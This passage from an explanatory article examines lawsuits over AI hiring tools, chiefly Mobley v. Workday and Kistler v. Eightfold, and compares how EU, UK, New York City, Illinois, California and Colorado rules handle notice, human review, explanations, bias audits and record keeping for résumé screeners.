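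These facts were enough for the case to continue, but they would be weak evidence at trial. If each application had a 3% chance of leading to an interview, about one in 20 people who sent 100 applications would get no interviews, even with no discrimination (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). If the chance were 1%, more than a third would get none. The email at 1:50 a.m. suggests that software rejected him, but the software could have been applying a simple knockout rule. If the employer had written that rule, Workday would have a good argument that it was no more responsible for the rejection than a maker of spreadsheet software would be.

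### From one applicant to 15,000

In 2025, Mobley asked the court to let him notify other people over 40 so that they could join his age claim. Under American age-discrimination law, they would join through a "collective action", which includes only people who sign up, whereas an ordinary class action generally covers everyone who fits its definition.

Lin agreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This phrase means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer saw the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

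Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. The order's main example is Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advert and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Lin thought a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation even if the software can't reject anyone by itself. She left the two sides to work out what counts, including whether any rating below "strong" does.

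Workday also argued that the applicants had too little in common. It said that employers choose whether to switch the AI on, that Mobley and the four people who had joined him by then were not qualified for every job they had applied for, and that some of them had received interviews or offers. Lin answered that the central question, whether the AI puts people over 40 at a disadvantage, was the same for all the applicants. She saw the injury as having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer without being the best person for the job. Qualifications could matter later, when the court decides who is owed money.

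The standard at this stage is low, and the decision's only direct effect was that other applicants would hear about the case. It did not find that Workday had discriminated. Workday warned that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might be invited to join. In July 2025, Lin added applicants screened by HiredScore, the product that grades people from A to D, according to the Clearinghouse. KCCR, a radio station, reported that people had until March 7, 2026 to sign up, and more than 15,000 did so.

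### The rulings of 2026

Workday has also argued that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported, though she dismissed some other claims and gave the plaintiffs a chance to rewrite them. In July, she refused to let Workday take the question straight to an appeals court, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The age claim could still fail on appeal, even if the plaintiffs win at trial, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have sided with employers on this question.

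On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the rewritten complaint proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination law doesn't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the law could protect them because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. At the hearing, she had called the company's argument "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday instead to the laws of all 50 states and other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

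She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure for adding it, without deciding whether it was true.

### Workday's defence

Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. The first point is a stronger defense against a claim of disparate treatment than against one of disparate impact, because a model that isn't given an applicant's age can still score her lower for something correlated with age.

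Workday set out a fuller defence in two filings on November 10, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which the company says would include millions of applicants at hundreds of employers. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective.

Workday says that recruiters at each employer made all the decisions, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent. The plaintiffs are challenging three features. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight measure how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built these features using different training data, and each customer configures them for itself.

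This is a serious objection to treating everyone's claim as one, since pooled figures can hide what happens in particular jobs, as they did at pymetrics. But a job-by-job analysis would make it harder to argue that millions of people have the same case. (The pymetrics results are not evidence about Workday's own résumé matching. Mobley alleges that Workday's software used pymetrics, while Workday's lawyers have said that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' tools.)

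Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the collective. If that is right, they may not belong in it, since an applicant whose employer had left the AI off has no claim about its recommendations. Applicants can't check whether the AI scored them, so many probably joined without knowing.

The company points out that the plaintiffs, in their statements to the court, described the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This undercuts the idea that a long run of rejections is evidence that the AI caused them, but it doesn't show that the AI had no effect. If a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 3%, she would lose about one interview for every 100 applications, and rejection or silence would be the usual result with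 or without the feature. An analyst would need roughly 5,300 applications to employers using the feature, and as many to employers not using it, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she rules for Workday, the named plaintiffs can continue, but other applicants would have to bring their own cases, which few could afford.

Lin has ruled only that the plaintiffs may try to prove their claims. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools put any group at a disadvantage, whether they kept any of these applicants from getting a job, or whether Workday acted as an agent.

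### Proof that only the vendor has

To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to identify a particular selection practice and show that it caused significantly worse results for a protected group. The defendant can then try to justify the practice. In a race or disability claim, for example, it can try to show that a test is related to the job. That could be difficult for a vendor that has never checked whether its scores predict job performance.

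A rejected applicant has almost none of the evidence. She usually doesn't know whether the employer had switched the AI on, how it scored her or who else applied. Experts told Reuters that this lack of knowledge and the complexity of such lawsuits could explain why there have been so few.

According to the 2025 order, Workday can see which customers have enabled its AI features. It also stores the applicants' data and can look up a person's Candidate Skills Match result if the customer consents. Its contracts normally bar it from looking at confidential personal data but make an exception for court orders.

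Discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could therefore answer questions that no outside researcher can. The plaintiffs could compare scores across groups for the same job, then check how often recruiters interviewed people with low scores. Workday's claim that employers make the decisions would look much stronger if recruiters ignored the scores, and weaker if almost nobody rated "low" got an interview. The best evidence might come from employers that switched a feature on partway through the period, because the plaintiffs could compare their hiring before and after.

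Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained so far contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used to estimate age. This would work for most people, but it would misclassify anyone who went to college late, and some applicants leave the year out. Even if the plaintiffs get better data, the public may not see much of it, since companies often ask courts to keep such records confidential and a settlement could end the case before trial.

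### Is a score a consumer report?

A lawsuit filed in January 2026, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, would let applicants see such data without first proving discrimination, if it succeeds. It tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers AI scoring tools, as Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

Despite its name, that law also covers reports used in hiring, such as background checks. An employer must tell an applicant that it will get a report on her, and it must have her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy. She can dispute mistakes with the company that produced the report, which normally has 30 days to investigate.

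The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's scores are reports of this kind, and that the company gathers information about people from sources other than their applications. Eightfold has replied that its software uses data that applicants or its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media. The source of the data could matter a great deal. A company that collects information about people and sells employers an assessment looks much like a background-check agency, while one that only compares a résumé with a job advert on the employer's behalf looks more like a supplier of office software. Mills still described the question as open in October 2026.

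If the plaintiffs win, applicants would have the right to dispute a report. Like an appeal to the employer, a dispute would help with factual errors but not much with a low score based on correct facts.

### A European ruling on who decides

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar question about loans. A German woman who had been refused credit asked SCHUFA, a credit-rating agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender often can't explain the score and the agency, which can, would have no duty to.

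Lin worried about a similar gap when she asked about the vendor with the secret filter. The European case did not involve hiring or discrimination, but a vendor whose grades determine which résumés a recruiter opens would find it hard to distinguish itself from SCHUFA. The vendor would have a better argument if the employer's records showed that recruiters regularly interviewed people with low grades.

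## What the law requires of employers and vendors

Discrimination law is mostly used after an employer has treated someone unfairly. Newer laws require employers and vendors to take steps beforehand: inform applicants, keep a person involved, explain rejections, test for bias and keep records. These duties often apply only if the software contributes enough to the decision, and lawmakers have set very different thresholds.

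| Law | Which screeners it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Software meant to filter applications or evaluate applicants | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU privacy law (GDPR), Article 22 | Those that make significant decisions without a person | In force since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Those that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
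| New York City Local Law 144 | Those whose output outweighs every other factor | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Any AI used in hiring decisions | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Those that replace human decisions at larger businesses | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Those that materially influence a decision | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

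The AI Act divides its duties between the "provider", usually the vendor, and the "deployer", the employer. It also covers American companies if the software's output is used in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a résumé screener can itself count as the provider, though few recruiters who paste résumés into ChatGPT are likely to know this.

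The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The bodies writing the standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and had published only one standard by October 2026.

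Vendors also have a reason to launch products before the new date of December 2027. A vendor with a screener on the market by then can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. It is unclear whether switching to another language model would count as a significant change. If so, some vendors may keep an outdated model to stay exempt. Otherwise, a vendor could switch models and remain exempt even if many of the screener's verdicts changed.

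### Telling applicants

New York City requires employers to tell applicants who live in the city that they use an automated tool, and what it assesses, at least 10 business days before using it. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lets employers do this with a general notice on their careers page. An employer can post the notice once, wait 10 business days, and screen everyone who applies from then on. Someone who applies through another site may never see the notice, and the requirement doesn't cover New Jersey residents who apply for jobs in Manhattan.

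New York City's guidance requires the notice to tell applicants how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, but it does not require employers to offer an opt-out. An applicant who just prefers a human reader may have no alternative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) instead describes the notice as telling applicants about a right to opt out.

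The Illinois law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker. It requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring, even if a recruiter has the final say.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules that start in California and Colorado in January 2027. In California, by the time a covered business collects applicants' personal information, it must tell them which kinds of information affect the screening system's output, how it uses the output and what role people play. In Colorado, a prominent public notice is enough at first, and applicants get the details after a rejection.

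The GDPR already requires European employers to tell applicants about solely automated decisions and the logic behind them. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system only helps a person decide. Employers can meet much of this duty with a general notice that doesn't help an applicant find out whether software rejected her.

### Keeping a person involved

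Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The law's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

Exceptions apply if the automated decision is necessary for entering into a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. European privacy regulators have suggested that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to make a shortlist. An employer with 2,400 would have a weaker argument, because a recruiter could read them in a week at a minute each. Consent is also doubtful, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse. An employer that relies on contractual necessity or consent must still let applicants contest the decision and have a person review it.

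Article 22 may still apply when a recruiter clicks the reject button. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as the decision because the lender drew strongly on it. The court set no numerical threshold for reliance, but an employer's logs could show how much its recruiters rely on a screening score. For example, if the software grades 1,000 applicants D and recruiters open only ten of those applications before rejecting all 1,000, the grade effectively decided the other 990 cases.

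The vendor's responsibility is less clear. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. SCHUFA was a controller, but a vendor that scores résumés on an employer's instructions is often only a "processor". The ruling may therefore apply to employers more easily than to vendors.

Britain has kept the EU's safeguards for automated decisions but dropped most of the ban on them. An employer there no longer needs one of the EU's three exceptions to let software reject applicants, though stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. These duties don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, which gives employers a reason to describe a quick glance as a review.

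Under California's more specific rules, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

New York City's standard is much looser. *The Rules of the City of New York* cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if an employer bases its decisions 40% on a model's score and 30% each on two other factors. It no longer applies if the employer weights all three equally, even though the same software still affects who gets an interview.

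These tests can have different results for different applicants in the same pool. A recruiter who opens only the 300 highest-graded of 2,400 applications may be meaningfully involved in those 300 decisions. For the other 2,100 applicants, nobody considered anything except the grade, so the New York and California rules should both apply. But the employer is the first to decide whether it is covered, and it may describe its process based only on the 300 applications the recruiter opened. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers fall outside the New York law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

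Colorado's law is harder to avoid. It covers a tool that guides or assists a decision if the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the state's draft rules of October 2026, regulators would presume that the output met this test whenever the decision-maker reviewed it and reached a result consistent with it. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation.

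A recruiter and a screener can agree often without either influencing the other. If each independently rejected 90% of applicants, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But the employer can rebut the presumption that the screener influenced the recruiter, for example by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. A record of her decision made before she saw the AI's score would be very good evidence of this. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove what influenced a recruiter they have never met.

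California also requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out of automated decisions or an appeal to a person who can overturn them. A business is exempt from this requirement if it uses a tool solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job, provided that the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Most résumé-screening vendors would probably say this describes their product. But few employers may qualify if regulators demand proof that the tool works, because vendors have published very little validation research.

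Under the AI Act, a person's involvement doesn't remove the employer's duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per application, so an employer could give a well-trained recruiter the power to override any output but only five hours to review 2,400 applicants.

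### Conditions set by the AI companies

Employers' and vendors' contracts with AI companies may also require human review. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits making automated decisions without human supervision if they materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment.

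Anthropic's September 2025 policy names résumé screening as a high-risk use. It requires a qualified professional to review the output before a decision is final, and disclosure that AI was involved. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said these requirements apply to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses, so it is unclear whether they cover a score that only the recruiter sees.

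These conditions give applicants little protection. An applicant isn't a party to the contract, so she probably can't enforce it, and the AI company usually can't see whether anyone reads the résumés. AI companies can also change their policies at any time. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may not have to meet any such condition, depending on the licence.

### Explaining a rejection

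European applicants have the strongest right to an explanation. Under the GDPR, someone subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." In February 2025, the EU's highest court considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the check used her data, and that giving her a formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that it could be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

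An employer that uses a checklist can easily explain a rejection. It can tell the backend applicant that she got 7 of 9 points, that she needed 80%, and that evidence of automated testing would have earned her the other two points. If a language model gives a single score instead, the employer has to test an edited copy of her résumé before it can truthfully say that this evidence would have raised her score.

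Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The applicant can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Digital Omnibus doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article seems to have applied since August 2026. However, the rule that classifies recruitment software as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so a request made under Article 86 before then may fail. The exemption for older systems could also defeat a request made after that date.

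From January 2027, Colorado employers must give a rejected applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. She can ask to have factual errors corrected, such as a missing line about testing, but not opinions or scores. The draft rules would also let her see her score or rank on request. Crenshaw objects that this could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer the model. An applicant would learn very little about a model from one score. Someone who submitted dozens of slightly different résumés could learn more, but an employer could limit repeat requests.

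California will give applicants the right to learn the screening tool's specific output and how the business used it. New York City's Local Law 144 does not entitle them to an explanation of a rejection.

An employer could try to meet any of these duties by sending the applicant the model's stated reason. None of these laws requires the employer to rerun the screener to check whether that reason affected the verdict.

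### Testing for bias

New York City requires an independent auditor to test a covered tool each year. The employer must publish the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for meeting both requirements, although a vendor can arrange the audit.

For tools that give scores, the auditor can compare groups by their "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can hide a gap in selection rates when few applicants advance. Suppose 1,200 men and 1,200 women apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and men score a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer advances the top 200 applicants, it picks about 118 men and 82 women, a ratio of 0.69,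 which fails the four-fifths rule even though the published ratio would pass.

The city's guidance allows several other shortcuts:

- An audit can pool data from different employers, even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs.
- If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements.
- Auditors can't estimate a person's race or sex, so applicants who don't report them are left out of the ratios.
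- The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

The law also does not require employers to act on a bad audit. They can publish the result and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when auditors made test calls about these tools to its hotline, 75% never reached the right department. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the city agreed to most of the recommendations.

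Illinois and California rely less on a published ratio. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone intended it. California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring tools, in effect since October 2025, allow an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, to count as evidence in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to run good tests, though an employer that fears the results could choose not to test.

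The AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to reduce it. To address bias by ethnicity or disability, they need information that European privacy law usually restricts. The Digital Omnibus lets vendors and employers process it when strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias.

### Keeping records

The AI Act requires vendors to build automatic event logging into high-risk systems. Employers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and vendors must keep the technical documentation for ten years. California's civil rights rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years. U.S. federal rules generally require private employers to keep applications for one year.

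Six months is a short time to keep a log that may be needed in a hiring dispute. An applicant rejected in January may not suspect the software until she talks to other people in the autumn, and by then the employer could lawfully have deleted the log. Four years is much better, although in Europe the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

Under the California and Colorado rules, the time of each click and a record of whether the recruiter opened the résumé would be better evidence of human involvement than a "reviewed by recruiter" label. An employer could put that label on every bulk rejection and still have a complete log.

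### What the federal government has changed

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC, which had supported part of Mobley's case against Workday a year earlier, then told staff to close by the end of September any complaints based only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991 and the order didn't change that law. But they now have to sue without an agency that could investigate at public expense.

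The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order can't cancel a state law, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* still described states and cities as acting on their own, without comprehensive national legislation.

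Colorado's situation is the most confusing. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one on 14 May 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the original in April. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. In late November, however, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the new law, and the attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Employers would be unwise to count on a further delay.

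### Too weak or too costly

Critics who find these laws too weak point mainly to New York. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers checked, only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The missing audits don't prove that anyone broke the law, because employers that decide their tools aren't covered don't have to post an audit or explain why. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found audit results from only five companies in the law's first months. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would have closed this gap and let applicants sue vendors directly. In Colorado, the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations have asked for stronger rules than those in the state's draft.

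Business groups argue that the duties are already too expensive. Crenshaw wants at least 12 months to comply after Colorado publishes its final rules, and complains that the state hasn't estimated the costs. He also says employers can't feasibly name every source of the personal data their vendors use. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only delayed those requirements. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed a wider package, which would also amend the GDPR, and expects it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers everything from cookie banners to data sharing, so it is a poor guide to the cost of regulating résumé screening.

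Paying for things like audits and legal advice is hardest on small employers, which have fewer hires to spread the cost over. California exempts most businesses with revenue below about $28 million, unless they handle a lot of personal data or make most of their money from selling it. Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

One objection to regulation is that it could push employers back to a less fair screening method. Some New York employers stopped using AI hiring tools because of the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Recruiters who read résumés without AI don't need an annual bias audit, though field experiments have found racial gaps in callbacks at ordinary employers. Applicants lost out if an abandoned tool was fairer than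 the recruiters who replaced it, but nobody seems to have measured whether that happened. A law that required employers to calculate the same impact ratios for human screening would remove the incentive to drop AI tools, but it would add paperwork for everyone.

The two complaints are compatible. In New York, an employer that admits its screening software affects hiring decisions has to pay for an audit and publish figures that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use. An employer can avoid both by saying that its managers make the decisions, even if it uses the same software in the same way. The law therefore puts the heaviest burden on employers that take it seriously. The AI Act applies its duties to any software meant for screening, which leaves less room for avoidance but also covers employers whose recruiters read every résumé.

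More active enforcement could reduce the advantage of claiming an exemption. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client warning, reports that the city's department has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. The department has also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. If an employer claims that its managers make the decisions, the department could then ask how many of the lowest-ranked applications those managers opened.
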